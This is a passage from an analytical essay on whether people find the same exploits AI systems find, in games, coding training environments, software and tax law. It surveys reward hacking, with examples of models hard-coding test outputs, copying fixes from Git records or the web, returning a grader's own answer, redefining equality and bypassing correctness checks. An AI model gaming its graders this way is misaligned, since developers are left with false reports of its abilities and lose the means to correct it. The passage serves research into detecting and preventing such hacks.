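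The amount of human searching also matters. Speedrunners had looked for glitches in the Sonic games, *Zelda*, *Metroid* and *Pulseman*, and people already knew five of the six clear cases from those games. Nobody had looked for glitches in hide-and-seek. An average across these cases depends mostly on how many of each kind are in the table.

The 15 finds are also not independent of one another. Both *Q\*bert* tricks came from one project, both KataGo attacks came from another, and one company's system found five of the others. A proper sample would require choosing the games in advance, recording every glitch the machine found, including the dull ones, and asking experienced runners which they already knew. Antithesis could probably do this with its existing system, since it can replay any moment from a run.

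The table has no case in which people independently found a trick after the AI did. This doesn't mean they wouldn't have, because news of the *Q\*bert* bug and the KataGo attacks spread quickly, and after that it was hard for anyone interested in those games to find the tricks without a hint. In 2020 a member of the Atari forum read about the AI, looked into the *Q\*bert* bug, and worked out a possible cause, in which an enemy's position keeps overwriting the timer that should end the level.

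## Reward hacks in training environments, and whether people find them too

No community searches training environments for exploits the way players search popular games for glitches. To judge whether people would find the same reward hacks as AI, we mostly have to compare the hacks that the environments' builders tried to prevent with the hacks that still worked.

### Full marks without the work

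A training task has an instruction and a grader, which is a program or another AI model that scores each attempt. The environment is everything the model can act on, such as a folder of code and the tools for editing it. Developers mainly use the scores for reinforcement learning, according to Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI.

One task in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems, concerns Django, a framework for building websites. Django let users open a command line for their database but didn't pass on the certificate files needed for an encrypted connection. The model gets the bug report and a copy of Django from before the fix, edits the code and submits the result. The grader then runs a set of tests, which supply a few made-up file names and check that Django passes them on. The model gets full marks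 if the tests pass.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, told Claude Sonnet 4 to pass the tests for 49 such tasks without solving the problems. For the Django task, the model wrote code that works only if the files have exactly the names in the tests, so anyone whose files have other names still has the bug. Training a model on this task would reward that code as highly as a real fix.

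Better tests would solve this problem. In other cases the scoring is reasonable but the environment is too open, for instance because it contains a copy of the answer. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) makes this distinction and adds that the boundary between the two is fuzzy.

### Two collections of surprises

Researchers were collecting reward hacks before language models became common. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), which Joel Lehman compiled with many colleagues, gathers first-hand accounts from people who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In one well-known case, an evolutionary system that was supposed to repair a sorting program made it return an empty list, which has nothing out of order.

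*Specification gaming examples in AI* (Krakovna, 2018) is a similar list that also covers reinforcement learning, including game cases such as *CoastRunners*. A later post by Krakovna and others at DeepMind compared specification gaming to a student copying another student's homework to get the right answers, which people have long done.

We can't use either collection to estimate how often people find the same hacks, because the stories, like the famous game cases, stood out for being surprising. The researchers' surprise also doesn't show that a hack was hard to find. Many programmers asked to cheat the sorting test would probably think of the empty list within minutes, but the researchers were trying to get programs repaired.

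### The same tricks in contests and car tests

Programmers knew about hard-coding answers long before AI systems did it. In *Hacking a ProgComp with Side Channels*, a contestant explains that programming contests hide their test cases because otherwise anyone could write the answers into the program. Even with the tests hidden, the contestant cheated by using indirect signals and had the best score on one problem by a factor of ten.

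Contests on Kaggle, where people compete to make predictions from data, have had many leaks in which the data gives away the answers. In a 2018 contest for the bank Santander, competitors worked out how to put shuffled rows and columns back in order. They could then use other rows to look up many of the values they were supposed to predict. In a contest to predict how quickly shelter animals would be adopted, the winning team hid leaked answers in its program. Kaggle disqualified the team in January 2020.

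Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during a test, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Rajan found a similar exploit among the wrong fixes in an open coding agent's training data. The code detects the random numbers that its tests use and returns answers from a prepared table.

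American regulators already knew that manufacturers might cheat this way, but not which cars were cheating or how. They had banned "defeat devices" decades earlier, and in 1998 makers of truck engines had agreed to a settlement worth about $1 billion over similar software. Even so, the government didn't accuse Volkswagen until September 2015, about seven years after the first of the cars went on sale in the United States. The investigation began after researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road.

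### Flaws that builders had tried to prevent

AI training environments have the same problem. SWE-bench takes its tasks from real projects, which use Git to record every change to their code. Developers had already fixed each bug, so a project's complete record contains the answers. The benchmark's makers tried to remove the later changes and believed they had succeeded. In September 2025, nearly two years after the benchmark came out, a user reported that AI agents were searching the record and finding later fixes.

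Any professional programmer can search a Git record, so people could easily have found this flaw. But they were using SWE-bench to test AI, and few had reason to attempt the tasks themselves. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, similarly learned of a flaw in a set of hacking puzzles because agents had found it. Someone had accidentally left an answer in a configuration file.

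Other builders made the same mistake despite the publicity. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models in early training retrieved fixes from Git records and copied code from leftover build files. DataCurve, the company behind the DeepSWE benchmark, caught Claude Opus reading answers in the Git record. According to Mentat's *The benchmark that caught itself*, DataCurve then had to retract some of its scores because its testers had leaked an answer to a model in the same way.

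Blocking the Git record isn't enough to stop a model from copying the fix if it has internet access. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, examined 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. In 57% of them, Claude Opus 4.8 found the published fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the Git record.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of such failures. The researchers trained teams of AI agents in 147 environments. One task was to write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into something a computer can run. The task's builders foresaw that agents might store the right outputs for the practice programs instead of writing a real compiler, so they tested each compiler on copies of those programs with different names and spacing.

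One agent used a compiler already in the environment to produce the right outputs, then stored them in a table that ignored names and spacing. The table worked on all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, against 289 for the best honest attempt. When Zarov and colleagues altered the programs more deeply, the table failed on 98.6% of them. The builders had built a defence against this type of hack but hadn't noticed the gap in it.

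Another task asked for a database server written in the language Rust. An agent submitted a Rust program that merely started a server written in Python. The builders had foreseen this too, but the restriction meant to prevent it had never worked.

Some hacks took much less ingenuity. In a task to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers, agents could print "error" for every input and earn 75% of the best honest score. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended with exactly that score. People who mark multiple-choice tests know that always giving the same answer can earn points, and builders of prediction models routinely check for this.

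### Graders that an AI outwitted

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes code for graphics chips, and claimed it could make programs 10 to 100 times faster. Outsiders couldn't confirm the speed-ups. The company admitted, in a statement reprinted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), that its system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the check for correct answers in a number of cases.

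People were capable of finding the flaw, since they understood it soon after the announcement. But they had suspicious results to investigate, so they didn't find it independently. Sakana later wrote in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* that existing benchmarks of this kind had exploitable loopholes. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists a common trick that also involves memory, in which the submitted program does nothing and the grader reads its "output" from memory the grader has used before. The list describes patterns the lab had already seen in AI-written code, so it doesn't show that people thought of them first.

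METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes more elaborate cases. METR, which evaluates AI models, had already tested its tasks on people and AI agents, partly to make the tasks robust to cheating. OpenAI's o3 still found ways to score without doing the work. On one task, it was supposed to write a fast program but instead found and returned the correct answer that the grader had already calculated. On another, it redefined "equal" so that any comparison with the right answer succeeded.

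Anthropic's November 2025 study, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, is often cited alongside these cases, but it examined the effects of learning reward hacks rather than who discovers them. Zarov and colleagues summarise it as finding that models that learned reward hacks in real coding environments went on to misbehave more broadly, including by sabotage. The researchers described the hacks to the models in instructions or training documents, a design that *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) later copied. People therefore knew these hacks before the models in the study used them, though they may originally have learned of the hacks by watching earlier models.

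The table below separates knowledge of the type of hack from knowledge of the particular flaw.

| Hack | Did people know the type? | Did people report the flaw before an AI used it? |
|---|---|---|
| Later fixes in SWE-bench's Git record | Yes, the makers had tried to remove them | No report known |
| Puzzle answer in a configuration file | Yes | No report known |
| Table of outputs in the C compiler task | Yes, the grader checked for tables | No report known |
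| Python server started by a Rust program | Yes, the builders had tried to block it | No report known |
| "Error" as the answer to everything | Yes | No report known |
| Memory flaw in Sakana's grader | Unclear | No report known |
| o3 returning the grader's own answer | Yes, in general terms | No report known |
| Hacks in Anthropic's study | Yes | Yes, the researchers described them to the models |

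People knew the type of flaw in at least seven of the eight cases but are known to have reported the specific flaw first in only one. This low count is weak evidence that people rarely find the flaws that AI finds. Builders normally fix the flaws they know about before an AI can use them, so the flaws that remain are almost always ones they missed. The novelty filter in published lists of software vulnerabilities has the same effect. Anthropic's study is the exception because the researchers left the hacks in on purpose.

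There also seem to be few types of hack. Rajan cites an audit called BenchJack that found 219 flaws across ten benchmarks and sorted them into eight classes. As with software vulnerabilities, matching hacks by type would therefore make the overlap between human and AI discoveries look almost complete.

### What human review missed

To calculate a useful rate, we would need to know how many hacks reviewers caught before training and how many appeared later. Zarov and colleagues come closest to providing this. They audited their environments before training, then merged another 305 fixes to the code of 114 environments during training. But they don't say how many problems they caught in the first audit, so the share of known problems that people found beforehand could be about half (if they caught 300) or about a tenth (if they caught 30).

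Many of the 305 fixes were for crashes or broken tasks. The largest category of reward hack was leaked answers, which affected 60 environments. Five other categories overlap with that one, so between 60 and 114 of the 147 environments (41% to 78%) needed at least one fix for a reward hack after training began. That is a high failure rate for the first audit, although some environments were added to the training later and may have had less review.

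One fix was to a task about checking cryptographic data. The reviewers calculated that a program could earn about 12,200 points by guessing at random, eight times the score of an incomplete but honest solution. Zarov and colleagues describe this as a simulation and don't mention an agent that tried it. If none did, the reviewers found a hack that the AI missed. However, Zarov and colleagues also write that they first discovered many types of problem in the agents' attempts rather than by reading code.

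SWE-bench Pro provides a better record of human effort. Its maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours on a second version, or about 33 minutes for each of its 731 tasks, and repaired or retired 480 of them. Rajan then had an AI model attack 100 tasks from the repaired benchmark, and it passed 23 of them with wrong answers (95% interval about 15% to 32%). The engineers may have spent much of their time on other defects, such as tests that reject correct answers, so we can't say what share of the hacks they caught.

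Terminal-Bench 2, which tests agents on command-line tasks, allows a small but more direct check. Its makers revised 28 of its 89 tasks after a community review, according to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026). Rajan found four wrong answers on the public leaderboard that had passed the original tests, and the revision fixed none of the problems that let them pass. The overlap between AI's finds and the reviewers' fixes was therefore zero out of four, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as about 53%. The wrong answers may also have been honest mistakes that happened to pass, and an AI model judged them wrong.

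The number of flaws that reviewers appear to have missed also depends on which AI looks for them. In Rajan's test of 49 human-reviewed tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 found hacks for 22%, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them for about 58% of the same tasks. If the reviewers had caught a fixed set of hacks, that set could overlap with a much smaller share of the newer model's hacks because it found more.

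In Rajan's results, when the attacking model couldn't see the official fix, 31% of its supposed exploits turned out to be that fix. The model had been told to cheat, but the easiest way to pass the tests for a small bug was to fix it. An audit that defined every passing answer as a hack would exaggerate how many flaws the human builders had missed.

Purely human reviews are also becoming harder to find. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes cleaning up coding environments and then having a "hack agent" search them for remaining leaks before training. The developers fix what it finds and run it again. A flaw that this process catches is no longer evidence of what people can find.

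### People and AI attacking the same tests

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest comparison between hacks that people thought of and hacks that AI found. The researchers first gave three leading models 1,968 command-line tasks and told them to pass without doing the work. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%.

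They then set up a loop in which one AI agent tries to hack a task, a second repairs the grader, and a third checks that an honest solution still passes. They ran the loop on 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench and tested the repaired graders against two kinds of attack by a stronger model. In one, the model invented its own hacks, and in the other it followed eight strategies that human researchers had proposed in public discussions.

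| Attack | Success before repairs | Success after repairs |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's own hacks | 39% | 17% |
| Strategies proposed by people | 50% | 39% |

The repairs more than halved the success of the AI's hacks but cut the success of the human strategies by only about a fifth. Zhong and colleagues think some of the human strategies needed creative leaps that AI agents currently miss. If so, these models are still far from finding every hack that people know.

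But the human strategies may be harder to block. All eight involve tampering with the software around a task, which fixing the grader can't always prevent. The agent looking for hacks in the loop was also a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a stronger one might have found more of the human strategies.

The results were different for KernelBench, where the task is to write fast code for graphics chips. Zhong and colleagues collected 15 hacking strategies from public reports, some found by people and some by AI. Attacks based on these strategies succeeded 62% of the time before the AI's repairs and 0% afterwards. The AI may have found the same weaknesses, or its repairs may have been broad enough to block strategies it had not found.

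The AI also found a hack that wasn't on the public list. KernelBench measures how much faster a program is than a standard one, so an agent can raise its score by slowing down the standard program. Agents that could read the grader's code found this hack twice. None found it in 49 attempts without the code, although an agent could think of the hack without it. A fair comparison with people would have to give both sides the same access to the grader.

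EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tested the reverse, whether models find exploits that people have planted. The researchers built 26 types of exploit into an environment of about 750 coding problems, then trained models in it. They found it harder than expected to get the models to hack, so an AI evidently doesn't find every exploit that people plant. However, the models were relatively small, and the researchers suspect that hacking learned on one problem didn't carry over to others.

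Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives people the same tasks and the same instruction to cheat. It wouldn't be hard to arrange, because Zhong and colleagues have released all 323 hackable tasks and 3,632 successful AI attempts. Researchers could give a sample of the tasks to programmers who hadn't seen those attempts and compare their hacks with the AI's.

### Why people might not find or report a hack

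METR unintentionally came close to running that experiment. It paid people to do its tasks and paid more for better scores, so they had a financial incentive to cheat. METR knows of only one case in which a person used the kind of hack that AI models used. By contrast, o3 hacked in 0.7% of its attempts on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where it could see the whole scoring function. METR doesn't say how many attempts people made, so the human rate can't be calculated.

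Most of these people probably thought cheating was wrong or feared losing the work. Asking o3 not to cheat had much less effect. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces METR figures showing that o3 hacked in 80% of attempts at one task with the original instructions, and in 95% when METR asked it to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. With 20 attempts in each case, that difference could be chance, but the request didn't help.

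People also had easier ways to cheat. METR occasionally caught someone starting the clock late, which improves a timed result without any technical skill. METR suggests that people might have used cleverer hacks if these simple ones hadn't been available. A human baseline for an environment should therefore rule out tricks that an AI couldn't use, or people will find those and stop looking for others.

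Contests show what people do when they want to win and the rules have loopholes. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues found several exploits in live contests to write fast code for graphics chips, including ways to manipulate the timer. The grader's code was public, and both people and coding agents took part. We can't use these contests to compare the two without knowing who submitted each exploit and whether an AI helped. Older contests are better evidence of unaided human skill, but contestants who cheat usually have good reason to keep quiet about it, as the winning team in the pet contest did.

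Someone who finds a hack may not think of it as one. Programmers look up existing fixes all the time, so a person who did so while testing an environment might consider it ordinary work. The builders would learn that the fix had leaked only if they examined how the person had reached the answer.

People have little financial incentive to search for reward hacks in training environments. Barber and Denain report that a training task typically costs between $200 and $2,000 to make, and one company estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task during training. At those prices, a builder can't pay someone to spend a week attacking every task. One founder told Barber and Denain that checking for reward hacks takes "many many iterations". Developers are usually the only customers who see the finished environments, so outsiders can't collect bounties for finding exploits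 in them.

AI systems also make far more attempts than people do. Zarov and colleagues checked their agents' work every one to three days, and each check covered between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. Suppose a person would find a hack in 0.7% of attempts, the same rate as o3 on METR's first set of tasks. Three human testers making one attempt each would have about a 2% chance of finding it, and people would need about 100 attempts for a 50% chance. In 10,000 attempts, an AI with the same success rate would find the hack about 70 times, and training would make the hack more common each time it scored well.

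## What the rate implies about risks that only AI would create

After Mozilla announced that Mythos Preview had found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, David Shipley of Beauceron Security remarked, "Nothing Mythos found couldn't have been found by a skilled human." Beauceron Security's *Claude Mythos signals a new era in AI-driven security* (2026) quotes the remark, which resembles Mozilla's own judgement. Even if people can find most of what AI finds, AI adds little to the existing danger only if they would have found it anyway.

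People don't always find what they could, as the 25-year-old OpenSSL flaws show. A human discovery also protects nobody unless the finder reports the flaw and somebody fixes it.

Some of the danger is new. A flaw does no harm until someone willing to use it finds it, and cheap AI searching lets many more people find it, including people with little skill. An AI system may also use an exploit that nobody asked it to use. Volkswagen's engineers knew their software cheated on emissions tests. In *The Coming AI Hackers* (Belfer Center, 2021), Schneier argued that an AI told to maximise an engine's performance and pass the tests might write the same kind of software without anyone realising. People had already invented that exploit, so it would count as overlap, but a company that cheats without knowing it is a new risk.

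A high overlap rate therefore implies a limit only on the harm from exploits people would otherwise have missed, and even that limit is weaker than it seems.

### Why a 90% overlap is weak comfort

Suppose an AI would find 50 exploits in a product, and human testers have a 90% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance that they catch all 50 is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so they have about a 99.5% chance of missing at least one.

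| Chance of catching each exploit | Average number missed out of 50 | Chance of missing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 99.5% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 39.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 4.9% |

People tend to miss related exploits together. If the 50 exploits formed ten groups of five, and the testers caught or missed each group as a whole, the chance of missing at least one would drop to 65%. They would still miss five on average, because missing a group would mean missing all five of its exploits.

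Counting exploits also ignores how much damage each could do. Suppose 49 of the 50 would each cause $10,000 of damage and the last would cause $10 million. Testers who caught 45 of the small ones but missed the large one would have caught 90% of the exploits but prevented only 4% of the damage. If testers are as likely to miss the large one as any other, it accounts for about 95% of the expected damage from the exploits they miss. In the studies of human researchers, severity was a poor predictor of whether a second person would find a flaw, so we can't assume that testers will catch the worst exploits.

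Testing is still worthwhile. In this example, it reduces the expected damage tenfold if somebody fixes everything the testers find.

### Three kinds of AI-only exploit

The right response to an exploit that only AI has found depends on why people didn't find it. They may have been able to find it but never looked, finding it may have been possible but too much work, or it may be beyond human understanding.

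| Kind of exploit | Evidence that would show it | Policy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Within reach but unsearched | Skilled people find it in a normal working time once someone pays them to search that system | More searching |
| Within reach but too costly | People can understand and check it, but finding it would cost them more than they could expect to gain | Cheaper searching |
| Beyond human understanding | Experts who have the working exploit, explanations and plenty of time still can't predict when it will work or how to stop it | Limits on use |

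It seems that nobody had looked for many of the exploits that only AI systems found in software and training environments. The professionals on the university network could have got into the old Dell controller, and few people had ever tried to cheat at SWE-bench. Paying people to search would probably have uncovered both flaws.

Tax law gives a better idea of what searching can cost. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, worked out the details of 36 known ways to reduce American taxes. Each took an expert at least nine hours to reconstruct and verify. Many American tax lawyers charge over $1,000 an hour, so checking one known strategy at that rate would cost at least $9,000. A search for new strategies would also mean paying to check many that fail. A bank might pay for such a search, but a public-interest group probably couldn't afford it.

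Efforts to make searches cheaper should also avoid making them needlessly expensive for honest people. Bug bounty platforms have responded to a flood of poor AI-written reports by demanding working demonstrations, deposits or proof of identity. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) notes that these rules barely burden attackers, who don't use the platforms. In the main numerical example of the paper's economic model, such rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to nine. If reading reports cost the software maker nothing, the rules would raise its total costs by 9%, mostly because attackers would reach more flaws first. If reading reports is expensive enough, the software maker is better off with the rules. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but a policy of cheaper searching has to cover the cost of checking reports as well as finding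 flaws.

None of the cases so far is a clear example of an exploit beyond human understanding. People learned the ring attack on KataGo well enough to use it themselves, and Mozilla's engineers understood the Firefox bugs. Schneier nevertheless guessed in the Belfer Center essay that AI would find some financial hacks "beyond human comprehension, which means we'll never realize they're happening." His guess is hard to test, because nobody can record an exploit they don't notice. But people may notice the effects of an exploit they don't understand, such as unexplained profits. Researchers could also test the guess by letting an AI make money in a simulated market, then asking experts how it did so.

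There may also be exploits that people can verify without really understanding. A TalksOnLaw interview with Scott Shapiro, a Yale law professor, raises this possibility for rule-based legal reasoning, where the logic might be correct but too complex for a human to follow. Hiring more people to search wouldn't help with these exploits. It would make more sense to limit how much an AI system can spend or change without approval, and to require that its actions be reversible.

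### Schneier's forecast

Schneier's 2021 essay treats any system of rules as something people can hack, so a tax loophole is a vulnerability and the accountants who look for loopholes are hackers. Schneier predicted that AI would eventually find thousands of vulnerabilities in software, tax codes and banking regulations. He expected financial systems to come first because their rules are easiest to put into a form computers can use. He thought ambiguity would protect most other human systems for some time.

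Schneier's prediction about software has come true. Ambiguity has probably protected the law less than he expected, because language models can work directly from legal text.

The essay makes two claims with different implications for the overlap rate. If AI finds hacks that people can't understand, the rate should be low for those hacks. If AI mainly changes the speed and scale of the search, it could do great damage even with an overlap rate of 100%. Schneier's example is a mistake in the 2017 American tax law that gave bereaved military families large tax bills. Everyone agreed it was a mistake, but Congress took about two years to fix it. If a legislature can close only ten loopholes a year and AI finds a thousand, it hardly matters that accountants might eventually have found them all.

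In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Schneier wrote that software makers can patch their products in days, but countries usually take years to amend their tax codes, and lobbyists try to block the changes. He was also confident that major investment banks were already secretly using AI to search for loopholes, though he gave no evidence. His more recent essay *AI doesn’t have to go rogue to break the world* (2026) suggests that the biggest threat may come from machines doing exactly what people ask.

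Other writers disagree about how well the law can cope. Shapiro (2026), in *Posting Through the Singularity*, argues that machines can find loopholes before lawyers do because they take rules more seriously than the people who wrote them. The essay *can we rely on law* is optimistic that legal tools can keep up even with superhuman loophole-finding if institutions prepare for it. Unlike a computer, which runs faulty code as written, a judge can reject an absurd reading of a statute.

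Schneier also expects defenders to benefit most in the long run, because they can use AI to test a law before passing it. Under a detailed proposal in Tax Notes (2022), congressional staff would run tax bills through a loophole-finding program before a vote, and judges' clerks would do the same with draft opinions. Such testing would help with new rules, but old ones would still need amending.

### Tests on tax law and other rules

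Blair-Stanek and colleagues also tested whether AI could invent tax strategies. For each of their 36 known strategies, they gave two models from 2024 the relevant law, a taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, but not the strategy itself. A tax expert judged that 11 of the 36 answers from OpenAI's o1-preview would work, compared with seven from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

One of o1-preview's 11 working tax strategies appeared to be entirely new. It would give one investor in a shared fund most of a loss and the other investors most of the matching gain. Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions and official documents and didn't find it, but tax advisers guard their plans closely, so somebody may have used it before. If people already knew the other ten strategies, the overlap rate would be 91%, but the researchers don't say whether people knew them. The study's design also favoured overlap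 because every prompt came from a scheme that people had already devised.

In *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2025), Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme recall predicting in 2022 that AI would be able to generate such strategies from legal texts alone. The models were much worse at recognising failures. When the researchers changed one step in each of the 36 known strategies so that the strategy could not work, OpenAI's o3 still judged 12 of them viable, and Claude 4 accepted 20. Anyone using those models to produce loopholes in bulk would have needed expensive experts to check them. Newer models may need much less help.

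Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap in both directions in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They reconstructed 32 sets of real rules as they stood before known loopholes were closed, then trained a small open model, Qwen3-30B, to score well under them without telling it to look for loopholes. It rediscovered 61% of the known loopholes, which is the reverse overlap, and four other models rediscovered 46% to 52%. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers found that 87% of Qwen3-30B's strategies matched a known loophole, which is an estimate of the overlap rate. At that rate, 50 finds would include six or seven that people hadn't documented.

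The 87% and the 61% may both be too high as measures of independent discovery. News reports and policy documents had described the loopholes, so the model may have read about them in training. Repeated sampling from the model found 54% of them even before any further training. But memory probably doesn't explain everything, because the trained model also found 52% of the loopholes that the researchers had planted in fictional worlds. The matching was also generous, with a single plan for buying cheap airline tickets matching nine of the ten reforms that airlines had made.

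But the unmatched strategies weren't necessarily new to people. In the simulation of drug-patent law, some of the strategies the model found later corresponded to reforms that members of Congress had proposed but not passed. Other unmatched strategies may not work outside the simulation, where the same AI model decided what happened and judged the matches.

The experiment is better evidence that AI might exploit rules without anyone asking it to. Liu and colleagues found that models often refused direct requests for loopholes, but almost never refused when the task was simply to maximise a score. When asked to criticise its own strategies, the trained model flagged only 37% of the loopholes it had found. In longer runs, it kept finding new loopholes for 100 rounds as earlier ones were closed, often by satisfying the wording of a new rule while using the same trick.

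*LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) trained AI agents to fight simulated lawsuits. The agents learned to run up an opponent's costs and exploit court deadlines. Lawyers know these tactics well, and the agents' score rewarded the tactics' effects, so the result isn't evidence that AI finds legal tricks people have missed.

*AIs Hacking the Law* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a German project that used language models to find "a substantial number of vulnerabilities" in German law. To the project's knowledge, nobody had recorded any of them before. The project doesn't report how many known loopholes the models also found, so this has the same problem as novelty filters in software. It also notes that courts neutralise most legal exploits by interpreting the law, so some of these vulnerabilities might not be exploitable in practice.

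Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles's *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a more formal approach, in which researchers translate tax law into code and let simulated taxpayers search it for profitable sequences of actions. This avoids relying on a language model's reading of the law, but the translation is laborious.

Not every loophole is dangerous. *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes a stricter standard, the "legal zero-day", proposed by Sadler and Sherburn. To qualify, a loophole must be a new discovery about the law that takes effect before courts can act, could seriously harm society and would take a long time to fix. An overlap rate for legal zero-days alone would be more useful than one that also counted minor tax loopholes.

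### Whether to keep a flaw secret

A government that discovers a software flaw can report it so that the maker fixes it, or keep it secret for spying. Secrecy is riskier if other people are likely to find the same flaw. Different estimates of that likelihood led to different advice. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, cited RAND's yearly rate of under 6% and concluded that American agencies "may be stockpiling just enough". Herr and Schneier (2017), in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, put the rate at 15% to 20% and called for a more rigorous look at the drawbacks of secrecy. They suggested that rediscovery of flaws the government was hiding might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. Both of these figures seem to predate the corrections that lowered their rates, and the one-third estimate also depends on a guess about how many flaws the government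 holds.

In a simple calculation, keeping a flaw secret for a year makes sense if its value to the government exceeds the chance of rediscovery multiplied by the harm that would follow. Disclosure becomes the better choice when the harm is more than about 18 times the value if the chance of rediscovery is 5.7%, or more than five times if it is 20%.

If an agency stockpiles 100 flaws and each has an independent 5.7% chance of rediscovery within a year, the chance that somebody else finds at least one that year is 99.7%. Clary also notes that thieves can steal hacking tools without rediscovering anything.

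Rates from before 2023 are now probably too low for this decision, because other people searching for flaws have AI too. If AI let them find a given flaw ten times as fast, a 5.7% chance of rediscovery within a year would rise to about 44%. Techdirt's *AI And Cybersecurity* argues that secrecy no longer has any benefit because governments must presume that adversaries can find and exploit the flaws. Like Torvalds's claim about kernel bugs, that may be a prudent assumption, but it isn't a measurement of how often others find the same flaws.

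AI also weakens the idea of a flaw that "nobody but us" can find. A flaw that no human can find may still be easy to find for anyone with a similar model, and such models spread quickly. Within about a month of the Mythos announcement, Schneier on Security reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already generally available, was comparable to Mythos in capability.

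Private researchers usually need to keep an exploit secret only until a fix is ready. At a yearly rediscovery rate of 20%, the chance that someone else finds it during a 90-day embargo is about 5%. If AI made other searchers ten times as fast, that chance would rise to 42%, but a 14-day embargo would reduce it to 8%. A shorter embargo is the obvious response when the software maker can produce a fix that quickly.

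Publishing the details of a legal loophole that may take years to close could lead to more exploitation than it prevents. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 of their tax strategies to researchers at the American tax authority but published only five.

### Whether human testing can set a limit

Red-teaming means having people attack a system before its release. A red team's list shows only the minimum number of exploits in a system, so even if skilled people find only a few, an AI might find many more.

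Suppose a product has 70 exploits, of which people can find 50 and only AI can find the other 20. Two human teams each find 40 of the 50, with 32 in common. Capture-recapture estimates the total as 40 × 40 / 32, or 50. The teams have found 48 between them, so they conclude that two remain when there are 22. Hiring more human teams would make them more confident that the total is 50.

Short tests also miss much of what people could find. By Lohn and Jackson's figures for a typical bounty programme, hunters would find about 13 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after the opening rush, and another 84 by the end of the year. They suggest that before a release, a fast search is more useful than a creative one, because it leaves fewer flaws for attackers. This makes sense if attackers search in much the same way, but an AI attacker might search differently.

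A developer has to run the AI to measure what share of its exploits a red team would also find. If the team independently found all 300 exploits that a model found, the rule of three would put the share the team misses below about 1%, provided the exploits were independent of one another. But the developer would already have the model's list and could fix everything on it, so the measured rate would be useful mainly for similar products that the developer hadn't yet searched with the model.

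Human testers can still help limit the damage from exploits they can't find. They can assume an AI has already found a way past one defence, start from there and see how far they get.

### Why stronger models may change the rate

Suppose a program has 100 exploits whose order of difficulty is the same for humans and AI, and people find the 30 easiest. An AI that finds the 25 easiest has an overlap rate of 100%, because people found all of those too. A stronger AI that finds the 60 easiest has a rate of 50%, and one that finds all 100 has a rate of 30%. The rate falls even though the human testers find the same 30 exploits each time.

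Whether real rates fall like this depends on how models improve. Lohn and Jackson compare an AI that searches ten times as fast as bounty hunters with a more creative one, whose rate of discovery falls much more slowly as the easy flaws run out. If "ten times as fast" means doing ten weeks of searching in one, their formula gives roughly these totals:

| Searcher | Found in one year | Found in ten years |
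|---|---|---|
| Bounty hunters | 100 | 420 |
| Faster AI | 390 | 1,660 |
| More creative AI | 270 | 2,520 |

People might eventually find much of what the faster AI finds, because it searches the way they do. The creative AI finds less in the first year, but more of its discoveries would take people a very long time to make. A test lasting a few weeks might therefore miss this difference, which matters most.

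The rate could also rise, because people may search more or use AI so routinely that nobody can separate their discoveries from the model's. The software will change too. If developers use today's models to remove flaws before release, the remaining flaws will be the ones those models missed, and a rate measured on old code won't apply to them. Researchers could separate these effects by keeping an unchanged copy of one program and a list of the flaws unaided people found in it, then testing each new model on that copy without giving it the list.
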